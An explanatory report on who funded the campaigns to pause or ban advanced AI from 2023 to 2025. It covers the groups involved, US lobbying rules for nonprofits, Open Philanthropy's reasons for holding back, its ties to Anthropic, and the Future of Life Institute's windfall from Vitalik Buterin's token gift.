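# Who Funded the Campaigns to Pause or Ban Advanced AI, 2023–2025

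## The groups, the donors and the rules on advocacy money

Restraint advocacy means campaigning for laws or treaties that would slow, pause or prohibit the development of artificial intelligence. Hardly anyone did it for a living before 2023. Some researchers had worried for two decades that very capable AI might escape human control, and a small philanthropic field had formed in response, but its donors paid mostly for research and for training new researchers. The groups that began in 2023 to ask governments to restrain AI companies needed money for salaries and lawyers, and they had to raise it from donors who were used to funding research and training.

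In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and to a small circle of private donors. They call it an elite-led project. Its members treated AI as a technical problem with little public profile, whereas climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes as social problems early on. The field also had close ties to AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. From the 2010s, many of the field's people and donors came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The largest EA-aligned grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, got most of its money from Facebook co-founder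 Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a second very large donor for most of 2022. He had set up a grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, whose staff announced in February that they hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, with AI risk among their main interests. The staff resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Groups that had counted on the fund's promised grants lost them, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators later tried to recover some of the money it had already paid out. So the campaigners of 2023 arrived just as established research groups were seeking replacement funds from the remaining donors.

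### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea of a halt to a wide public. The institute is a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. In the letter, dated March 22, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it.

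In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff explained that the proposed six-month pause covered only new training runs above the level of GPT-4, which very few companies could attempt. Other AI research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. Staff answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some computing threshold. The companies were to use the six months to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. If they would not stop quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

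No company stopped. Six months later, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and the letter's organizer, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". By then the institute had shifted its emphasis to law, as its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) shows.

A letter of this kind costs little to produce. The institute's own staff wrote this one after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. Continuing to press the demand afterwards takes paid staff who work on it every week.

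### The new groups

PauseAI took its name from the letter. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and staged the first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its American counterpart is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who began as a lone organizer living on individual donations and a small grant. Both groups started work before they were legal entities. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the Dutch foundation to February 13, 2024, nine months after the group began.

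Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024 as a breakaway from this movement. Both had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to break the law as civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown them out. Stop AI removed both founders in 2025.

The other two groups took their case to legislators. Four volunteers, none with any political experience, launched the Center for AI Policy in Washington in June 2023. ControlAI started in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It first campaigned against "responsible scaling policies", voluntary company policies that let a laboratory train stronger models as long as it meets safety conditions it wrote itself. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes these policies as permission to scale without limits and credits the group with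 keeping an endorsement of them out of the summit's communiqué. That claim comes from the group itself, and other people at the summit had their own reasons for leaving the phrase out.

| Group | Founded | Country | Legal form | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Netherlands | Dutch foundation with charity tax status (2024) | A pause in training the most powerful general AI systems |
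| PauseAI US | Active by 2024 | United States | 501(c)(3) | An international treaty to pause frontier AI development |
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023 | United States | 501(c)(4) | Mandatory audits, and a federal office able to block a model's release |
| ControlAI | October 2023 | United Kingdom, later also United States | UK company limited by guarantee; US 501(c)(4) | A prohibition of superintelligence |
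| Stop AI | 2024 | United States | Calls itself a civil resistance organization | A permanent ban on AI smarter than humans |

MIRI is much older than the new groups. Yudkowsky founded it to speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Around 2005 its staff concluded that such a system might kill everyone, and they spent most of the next two decades on the technical problem of preventing that. By 2023 and 2024 they expected further AI development to lead to human extinction by default. They turned to policy and public communication, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

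### Pause, prohibition, regulation

These groups were asking for different things, and a donor could easily be willing to fund one demand but not another, though news coverage tends to lump the groups together as people who want to stop AI.

A pause is a halt to training more powerful AI systems until agreed safety conditions are met. The 2023 letter set a minimum length. PauseAI's version has no end date and lasts until developers know how to build such systems safely. Both versions halt training runs but let people keep using existing systems.

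Prohibition means a legal or treaty ban on building superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban may include conditions for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. ControlAI also calls for a prohibition. Stop AI goes further and wants a permanent ban on any AI smarter than humans. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes the group as seeking a binding international ban through civil disobedience like that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

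The Center for AI Policy's model bill proposed binding regulation without a halt. Companies would have to submit their most advanced systems to private auditors, and a small government office could block a release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, wrote in 2025 that "we're not advocating for a pause on AI development" and that the center only wanted the government to be able to order one.

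These groups overlap more than the definitions suggest. When the Center for AI Policy first introduced itself, its staff described their aim as a "stop button for AI", with licensing and emergency powers to shut development down. They added that governments would "likely need to prevent unsafe AI development for multiple years". That view is close to PauseAI's, though the center's bill was much milder. ControlAI moved toward stricter demands. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a system; the call for outright prohibition came later. PauseAI US told donors in late 2024 that it did not need to win its treaty to do good, because most of its effect would probably come from making more moderate measures easier to pass. A donor who wanted audits and licensing could therefore,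 in principle, have funded a group calling for a pause. The fundraising page argues that such calls help moderate measures pass, but it does not measure the effect.

### Who may pay for lobbying

Three of the five groups in the table have American entities, and for those, tax law strongly affects who can fund what. Most US nonprofits of this kind take one of two forms, each named after a paragraph of the tax code.

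A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of its activities. Because the threshold for "substantial" is unclear, a charity can instead choose a formula under section 501(h). It may then spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of its first $500,000 of annual spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million. At most a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. Elmore reports in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that she took this option. PauseAI US was budgeting a little under $300,000 a year at the time, so its allowance would have been just under $60,000, with less than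 $15,000 of that available for grassroots lobbying.

The limit is looser than it looks for a protest group, because the formula defines lobbying narrowly. A message to a legislator counts only if it takes a view on specific legislation, and a message to the public generally has to include a call to action as well. A march past OpenAI's offices or a billboard about extinction does not count. A treaty counts as legislation only once American negotiators have taken it up with other governments, so on a plain reading a charity can call for a pause treaty that nobody is negotiating without using any of its allowance. The limit becomes a real constraint when a group campaigns on a specific bill. PauseAI US counts 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails that it prompted. How much of this used up the allowance depends on what the callers asked for.

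A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and may also back candidates, as long as this is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction. The Center for AI Policy chose this form because its whole purpose was to propose a bill to Congress and urge its passage. It also endorsed two congressional candidates. ControlAI's American arm is also a 501(c)(4), according to its *About Us* page. The British arm, registered as Secure Future Research Ltd according to ControlAI's *Privacy Policy*, is a nonprofit company and falls outside these rules.

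Many rich families hold their charitable money in private foundations. These are also 501(c)(3)s, but they face stricter rules. The government taxes their lobbying spending at 20 percent, including grants they earmark for lobbying, and in practice foundations treat the tax as a ban. A foundation can still legally give an unrestricted grant to a public charity, which can then lobby with the money up to its own limit. If the recipient is a 501(c)(4), the foundation has to restrict the grant to charitable work and follow up on how the group spent it.

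New groups may also have to wait a long time for charitable status, and foundations rarely give to groups without it. Elmore wrote that setting up PauseAI US as a charity, with a 501(c)(4) Action Fund beside it, could take more than a year and a half. In the meantime, new groups usually rely on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives tax-deductible gifts on their behalf. Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, sponsored PauseAI US and kept 5 percent of every donation, including those that came in by other routes. Legally, the donor gives to the sponsor, so lobbying with the money counts against the sponsor's lobbying allowance. The arrangement ended when PauseAI US got its own charitable status.

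### What $100,000 buys

Suppose an American donor has $100,000 to give to a small group that will have no other income that year and will spend the whole gift. If the group is a charity, assume it has chosen the 501(h) formula. The individual donor pays the top income tax rate of those years, 37 percent, and can use the whole deduction.

| Donor and recipient | Reaches the group | Most it can spend on lobbying | Support for candidates | Cost to donor after tax |
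|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual to 501(c)(3) | $100,000 | $20,000, of which $5,000 grassroots | None | $63,000 |
| Individual to 501(c)(4) | $100,000 | $100,000 | Some | $100,000 |
| Individual to a group under a fiscal sponsor charging 5 percent | $95,000 | Whatever the sponsor allows out of its own limit | None | $63,000 |
| Private foundation to 501(c)(3), unrestricted | $100,000 | $20,000, of which $5,000 grassroots | None | No further deduction |
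| Private foundation to 501(c)(4), restricted to charitable work | $100,000 | Nothing | None | No further deduction |

For the same after-tax cost of $63,000, an individual can fund $100,000 of a charity's work, at most a fifth of it lobbying, or $63,000 of work at a 501(c)(4), all of which can be lobbying. The 501(c)(4) gift is worth about three times as much to a donor who wants to pass a bill. The tax-deductible gift to a charity is clearly better for funding protests and public warnings.

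A charity's lobbying allowance also depends on its size. One that spends $1 million a year has an allowance of $175,000. It could put an amount equal to the entire gift into direct lobbying, as long as other donors cover the rest of its work. Small new charities get the smallest allowances, which is one reason to run a 501(c)(4) alongside a 501(c)(3). HIC, a grassroots group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has done this from early on, using its 501(c)(3) for public education and volunteer training.

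Under the rule in the last row of the table, a private foundation that supported the Center for AI Policy's bill could not pay the center to lobby for it, which left individuals and other 501(c)(4)s to do so. For this reason, the forum post *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* advises that individuals do more good by giving to 501(c)(4)s than to charities. But a large funder that wants to pay for lobbying can legally do so by setting up a channel for money on which no one took a tax deduction. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy made large grants to both the charitable arm and the lobbying arm of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group.

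## Open Philanthropy: why the largest funder held back

Open Philanthropy had more money for AI safety than any other donor and a legal way to pay for lobbying, but it gave little or nothing to the groups campaigning for a pause. Its staff gave their reasons piecemeal, in essays and forum comments, and some of the likely reasons came from its main donor instead.

### Its share of the money

Moskovitz and Tuna gave through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. Open Philanthropy's staff found and vetted possible grants, and the couple could decline to fund them.

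In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd (2025) estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came through this channel. Todd had just helped evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder. He added that organizations that could get Good Ventures money often relied on it for about 80 percent of their income.

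Later figures are higher. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates the organization's AI safety giving in 2025 at about $400 million, roughly 70 percent of all the giving in its table. The numbers are partly guesses, and the table leaves out the Future of Life Institute. The digest's estimate for 2026 is $1 billion, which would be only a little over half of a much larger total, because other big donors, including the advisory group Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, are expanding or have just started giving.

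When a funder this large stays out of an area, the groups working there have to compete for the remaining money. Todd guessed that groups in the areas Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. In the round he had worked on, he thought they faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as they otherwise would have.

### Doubts about a pause

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists six grants, totaling $1.912 million, to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. The largest, $1.186 million, was for reducing risks from AI, and the other five were general support of between $100,000 and $250,000 each. The last grant dates from 2020, about three years before the letter, so the letter cannot be why the grants stopped.

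*We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) is probably the most detailed argument about pausing from anyone senior at Open Philanthropy. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky published it in October 2023 as his personal view. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if companies built very powerful systems soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would adopt a pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements in AI capability, the production of chips for large training runs, and new algorithms that make training more efficient. The pause might last for decades, perhaps with small, carefully checked steps forward in between. That is far longer than the six months in the letter, and the pause would cover more than PauseAI's demand, which concerns training runs.

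He doubted that campaigning for a pause would produce this one, and thought it might lead to a "partial pause" instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or a law might ban large training runs but not work on chips and algorithms. Developers would then accumulate better chips and methods during the ban. When it lapsed, or when someone found a way of scaling that it did not cover, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. Badly drafted rules might also depend on companies' honesty, so that careless companies would carry on while cautious ones stopped.

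Karnofsky thought a moratorium on training runs above the current state of the art would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced and likely to end when the other party took power. He had little confidence in either judgment.

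Karnofsky's two examples differ largely in public support, which protest groups try to build. He partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that "at least someone should be trying it", since the attempt would show how feasible it is to mobilize the public. He put his own effort into responsible scaling policies, the company rules that ControlAI was attacking at the same time. He liked them because people who disagreed about the size of the risk might still agree that companies should stop under certain conditions. He also wrote that these policies would not be enough, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than companies' own rules.

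Doubts like these are a good reason not to build a funding strategy around a pause, but they don't really explain giving nothing. A funder with exactly Karnofsky's views could have made a small grant to somebody willing to try what his footnote recommends. One reader told him roughly this, saying he had great influence over Open Philanthropy's money and should use it. But Karnofsky later said he was doing little grantmaking by then, so the essay is only weak evidence of how his colleagues decided on applications.

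### Too few staff, and fear of backlash

In the months after the Bletchley summit, someone asked a member of Open Philanthropy's staff why it was not funding the best-known AI advocacy groups. The staff member, who stressed that the opinions were personal, said that the organization's strategy was favorable to communications and advocacy, but that it had taken a while to hire people who knew enough about such projects to start funding them. The staff member agreed that Open Philanthropy had published less of its thinking than would be ideal, but said that in an increasingly adversarial environment, more openness could hurt the groups it worked with.

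In the reply, the staff member also commented on several of the new groups. The Center for AI Policy seemed to be doing good work so far, though its track record was short. The staff member thought ControlAI should have called responsible scaling policies insufficient rather than counterproductive, since its criticism might have discouraged companies from adopting any. The staff member was undecided about Elmore and PauseAI. A protest over open-source AI, where activists gave Meta employees copies of a research paper, seemed good to the staff member, as did making the public aware of catastrophic risk. Calling specifically for a pause might start a useful discussion of narrower rules, but it might also backfire with the experts policymakers listen to. The staff member also thought that activists of this kind sometimes overstated or oversimplified their case.

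These opinions reflect a general worry that a poor campaign can do more damage than a poor research project, which usually only wastes money. A poor campaign can persuade legislators that everyone who worries about AI exaggerates, or tie the issue to one political party, making the work harder for better campaigners. The staff member wanted AI safety to stay reasonably bipartisan and was very nervous about winning in the short term with bad arguments.

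This is the most direct evidence available on why people at Open Philanthropy hesitated over PauseAI, though it comes from one employee who was not speaking for the organization. The shortage of staff is believable for 2023 but much less so for 2025. The funder made 226 AI safety grants that year and, by the bulletin's current count, has about 70 people working on the subject. Doubts about protest tactics can't fully explain the decision either, because Open Philanthropy later turned down the Center for AI Policy too, which met with congressional staff and which this employee had praised.

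### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024 the donors at Good Ventures announced that they were leaving a handful of areas, which together made up less than 5 percent of the foundation's yearly giving, and that by default they would not take on new causes in the near term. They said they had spread themselves too thin. They described the decision as their own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and acknowledged that they were very likely passing up significant opportunities. Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, told readers from the EA movement that his staff would hold a grant to a higher standard if it was likely to take up the donors' limited time (*An update from Good Ventures*, 2024).

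Neither announcement came with a list of the abandoned areas. Todd later drew one up, in his own categories:

- a good number of think tanks on the Republican side, among them the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions that would remain even if AI were aligned, for instance whether digital minds can be sentient
- the rationality community, a network around the website LessWrong, in which he included MIRI
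- outreach to high school students

The list does not include pause campaigns. It does include MIRI, but Todd grouped MIRI with LessWrong and related organizations, and the cut came before MIRI's book. So the 2024 withdrawal does not by itself explain why PauseAI or ControlAI went without money. It is useful mainly because Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics in the comments on Berger's post, and his replies apply to protest groups at least as well as to the areas he was leaving.

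He explained that he had enough money, but that each area he supported also took up his energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress. He no longer wanted to accept that for work he was not convinced by. The cuts fell roughly where his conviction was low and the "pain potential" was highest. He objected when readers called this public relations, which he thought was too narrow. One of his examples was anxiety about retribution for the couple's work in national politics that year.

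Moskovitz also did not believe that a donor could shift the blame to a grantmaker. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. The grant was for something else, and Moskovitz had not even voted for Boudin, but people in the city still resented him for it. He had once suggested giving a lump sum to an independent body that would choose its own grants. His team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway, and he came to agree. He added that he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgment either.

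Moskovitz does not mention pause campaigns in these comments, but it seems fairly safe to infer that reputational concerns were a reason for refusing them. A group that marches on the offices of AI companies attracts far more attention than its budget would suggest, and reporters will want to know who funds it. A donor who expects to be held responsible for a grantee's later, unrelated choices would have to be very sure of such a group before supporting it.

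Good Ventures loosened some of its limits on October 1, 2025. It would again consider work on digital minds, and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy groups, case by case. Berger did not think this was a huge change. The next day Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, published the essay *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) to bring in other donors. Staff wrote that some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative groups, still fell outside Good Ventures' scope. They acknowledged that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and that others could correct their blind spots. They also estimated that the grants they recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures was spending on AI safety.

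The essay gives another possible reason for holding back, one that implies no criticism of the applicant. Staff argued that in policy work it matters whose money a group takes. A conservative group has more influence if its donors are recognizably conservative, and a group working on European policy is better off with European donors. Elmore made a similar point to donors in 2024, telling them that PauseAI US was independent of both the AI companies and Open Philanthropy. But she had earlier tried to interest Open Philanthropy in a pause, so she had not chosen to go without its funding.

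### Lobbying law and the advocacy it did fund

The law explains very little of why Open Philanthropy held back from funding the pause groups. Todd attributes one gap in Good Ventures' giving to the rule that foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. But PauseAI US could take foundation money through its fiscal sponsor, and most of its protest work fell outside the lobbying limits. Open Philanthropy could also pay for lobbying, as it did at Americans for Responsible Innovation.

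Open Philanthropy had also funded advocacy before. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes proudly of his early grants to the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. He recalls that in the early and mid-2010s, many academics believed zoning rules raised housing costs, but almost nobody was organizing around the issue. A few small grants to Californian groups and to the first YIMBY conference were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder. He also credits the organization's animal welfare program with improving the lives of more than three billion farm animals, mostly by getting companies to commit to better conditions.

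In 2023 the pause groups could have described themselves in much the same way, as small, untested and neglected groups in a cause where a modest grant would have made Open Philanthropy the leading donor. But academic opinion on housing was already moving toward the activists' position before there were many activists, whereas experts disagreed sharply about a pause. The staff member worried that campaigners would put off the experts whom legislators trust.

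In AI policy, Open Philanthropy mostly funded people who could advise officials in private or write for them, a form of advocacy that depends on access to government. It supported the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, from its founding, and funded AI policy advocacy there. It also funded the advocacy of Sam Hammond at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that Todd later said Good Ventures had stopped funding. In a 2024 blog post quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Berger argued that without Open Philanthropy's grantees, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help when chatbots became popular, and policymakers would have been slower to act.

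### The ties to Anthropic

In 2024, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy "will not fund us for political reasons". According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), she has since publicly accused the funder of refusing her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Anthropic is the AI company that makes the Claude models. Elmore says that the refusal came in 2023, that staff gave her nonsensical reasons for not looking into a pause, and that she now believes they lied to her.

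These claims rest on her own account of private conversations. The earlier one is also ambiguous, because in the same 2024 post she called PauseAI US a political organization that many charitable funders exclude. By "political reasons" she may have meant something closer to Moskovitz's worries than to Anthropic's profits.

Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic are close and easy to document. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Karnofsky is married to Amodei and used to share a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. At the top of his 2023 essay, Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 but kept his board seat for the time being. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he wrote that Open Philanthropy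 would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its grants. When a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money from a pause, Karnofsky replied that he had a "significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and that his wife had no immediate plan to part with all her shares. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its responsible scaling policy.

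Luke Muehlhauser's position bears more directly on Elmore's complaint. When Elmore approached Open Philanthropy in 2023, Muehlhauser ran its AI policy grants and sat on the board of Anthropic, which a pause would have stopped from training its next models. He left the board in 2024. Anthropic wrote in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* that Muehlhauser stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

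Others moved later, including Joe Carlsmith, who announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would start at the company in November 2025 after almost seven years at the funder. He had worked mainly on research and big-picture strategy, and his move in 2025 is weak evidence about a refusal in 2023.

Financial ties to AI companies are another possible reason. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, they no longer stand to profit personally from that stake, but the amount they can give away still depends partly on how well Anthropic does. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021.

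The conflict of interest was real, but it is harder to say whether it determined Open Philanthropy's decisions, and some of the evidence points away from Elmore's conclusion. Karnofsky had more to lose from a pause than anyone else at Open Philanthropy, yet he wrote publicly that he would choose a pause and that someone should campaign for it. Muehlhauser gave up an influential board seat because of the conflict. Many groups that were not calling for a pause also went without Open Philanthropy's funding. Todd noted that it was giving nothing to the Center for AI Safety and had given nothing recently to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

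A conflict of interest can influence people who don't intend to favor anyone. Staff with friends and relatives at Anthropic would hear more about the merits of responsible scaling policies than about the merits of picketing AI companies. In 2024, one critic had the impression that the few applied policy projects Open Philanthropy funded mostly promoted things Anthropic already supported, such as better ways of testing models and more money for the federal standards agency.

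As far as the record shows, the funder has not publicly answered Elmore's accusation. Transformer, which discloses that this funder is its main source of money, quotes a statement from it about its growing work with other donors, but nothing on the accusation. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to groups that benefit from its work, and that these ties can create actual or perceived conflicts. Outsiders can more easily check whether such a policy was followed when there is a grant to examine. Refusals normally leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell who took part in this one.

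Open Philanthropy's doubts about the policy and its dislike of the reputational risk would be enough to explain its refusal, even if Anthropic played no part. There is also better evidence for both than for Anthropic's influence. But some of the people who had those doubts also had motives for finding them convincing, and it is fair for Elmore to point that out.

### Coefficient Giving in 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to separate itself from Good Ventures as it took on more donors. According to Berger's letter, it directed over $1 billion to all its causes that year, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. Berger also admits that AI has advanced faster than he expected, and that people who predicted very rapid progress have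 been more accurate than he has. He is responding by spreading the money across many approaches, writing that "we don't have a single theory of change" for making AI go well.

In principle that leaves room for a bet on restraint advocacy, but the policy program has focused on research and expertise. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited applications worldwide for work such as research and training programs. In July the organization hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to run its US AI policy grants, as it announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser, who previously ran those grants, keeps the international side. Watney wants philanthropy to keep "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and to bring in capable people who can argue over them, which sounds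 much closer to the Institute for Progress's approach than to PauseAI's.

Moskovitz's own money has become a little less restricted. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists him and Jaan Tallinn among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new grant program that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026. Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, was Moskovitz's most persistent critic in the 2024 exchange. He complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building alternative sources of funding, including Lightspeed Grants, the program that gave Elmore one of her first grants. The new program's expected grants for 2026 total about $20 million, and its evaluators could in theory choose a campaign group.

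Coefficient Giving is about to have much more money to give away. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that it was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, and described it as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and one of the two main routes by which new AI fortunes are likely to reach charities. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion in all, at the company's February 2026 valuation. Coefficient Giving therefore has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's leaders than Open Philanthropy had in 2023. Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would see little of the money.

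## The Future of Life Institute and the Buterin gift

The Future of Life Institute had a large sum of its own, acquired more or less by accident, so it could fund campaigns that Open Philanthropy avoided. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of its tax filings, shows that the institute spent less than half a million dollars in 2020 and ended the year with $2.4 million. A year later it had $537 million. Nearly all of the increase came from a single gift of a joke cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, who had expected it to bring in a few percent of that amount.

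### A gift of meme coins

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain network whose currency is ether. The creators of Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency token, sent him half of their supply, hoping the association would promote it. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* summarizes his account of what came next. The price soared until his tokens were worth more than $1 billion on paper. He expected the bubble to burst quickly, so he hurried to swap some of them for ether and donated the proceeds to several causes. In 2021 he gave half of the remaining tokens to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort for India, and half to the Future of Life Institute.

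At the market price, the institute's tokens were worth about $665.8 million. Buterin expected them to bring in $10 million to $25 million, but the institute got about $500 million.

These numbers are so far apart because few people were trading the token. A market price is only the price of the latest trade, which may have been small. Someone with a huge holding soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less and less from the next ones. On the automated exchanges where many such tokens trade, the effect follows from a formula. The exchange keeps a pool of *x* tokens and a pool of *y* dollars, and sets its prices so that *x* times *y* stays constant, ignoring fees. The quoted price is *y*/*x*. A person who sells *s* tokens in one go receives

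*y* × *s* / (*x* + *s*)

dollars, which is always less than *y*, however many tokens the person sells. Suppose the pool holds $20 million, along with tokens worth another $20 million at the quoted price. Somebody now sells tokens that are worth $665.8 million at that price. The seller has about 33 times as many tokens as the pool and receives $19.4 million, or 3 cents on the dollar. The pool in this example is invented, but it shows how a reasonable person could look at $665.8 million in tokens and expect to get $10 million to $25 million for them.

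The example also assumes that no new buyers turn up. They often do during a craze, and a seller who spreads out the sales can sell to them. The institute's 2021 tax filing records $670.5 million in contributions and a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. If nearly all of that loss came from the tokens, the institute got about 81 cents for each dollar of their paper value, or about $542 million. That is slightly more than Buterin's round figure.

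### Moving the money into related charities

The Future of Life Institute held the money for only about a year. Its *2023 financial statement* shows that in 2022 it paid out $372.7 million in grants and lost $150.8 million on investments, as stocks and cryptocurrencies both fell sharply. It received $21,898 in new donations and ended the year with $11.6 million.

About half of the grant money went to two new charities with close ties to the institute. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. It does not account for the other $185 million. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organization, and from the Lightcone Commons grant program that he announced.)

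Lightcone's filing for 2022, reproduced on the website Siviq, lists Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn as its four directors. All four also sat on the Future of Life Institute's five-member board. Lightcone had no employees, and at the end of the year it held $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities. The institute's *Finances* describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, and Lightcone evidently holds at least some of it.

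This arrangement makes the institute's own filings easy to misread. The institute finished 2023 with net assets of $1.2 million, half of what it had before it received any tokens, and now depends on Lightcone to send it money each year. A Politico report from March 2024, which a blog reposted under the title *ai apocalypse* (2024), put the institute's assets far above those of most other AI groups and many well-known policy organizations. That was a fair description of the institute and its related charities together, but not of the institute alone.

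### Spending from 2023 to 2025

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists Lightcone's payments in 2023 and 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | 9.20 | 7.26 | 26.72 |
| Marketing and communications | 0.96 | 1.86 | 5.79 |
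| Payroll | 2.59 | 3.56 | 5.02 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.90 | 2.03 | 4.37 |
| Contracts and awards | 0.66 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| Travel and events | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| Everything else | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| **Total spending** | **16.32** | **17.40** | **46.19** |
| Received from Lightcone | 4.25 | 21.05 | 45.20 |
| Received from all other donors | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

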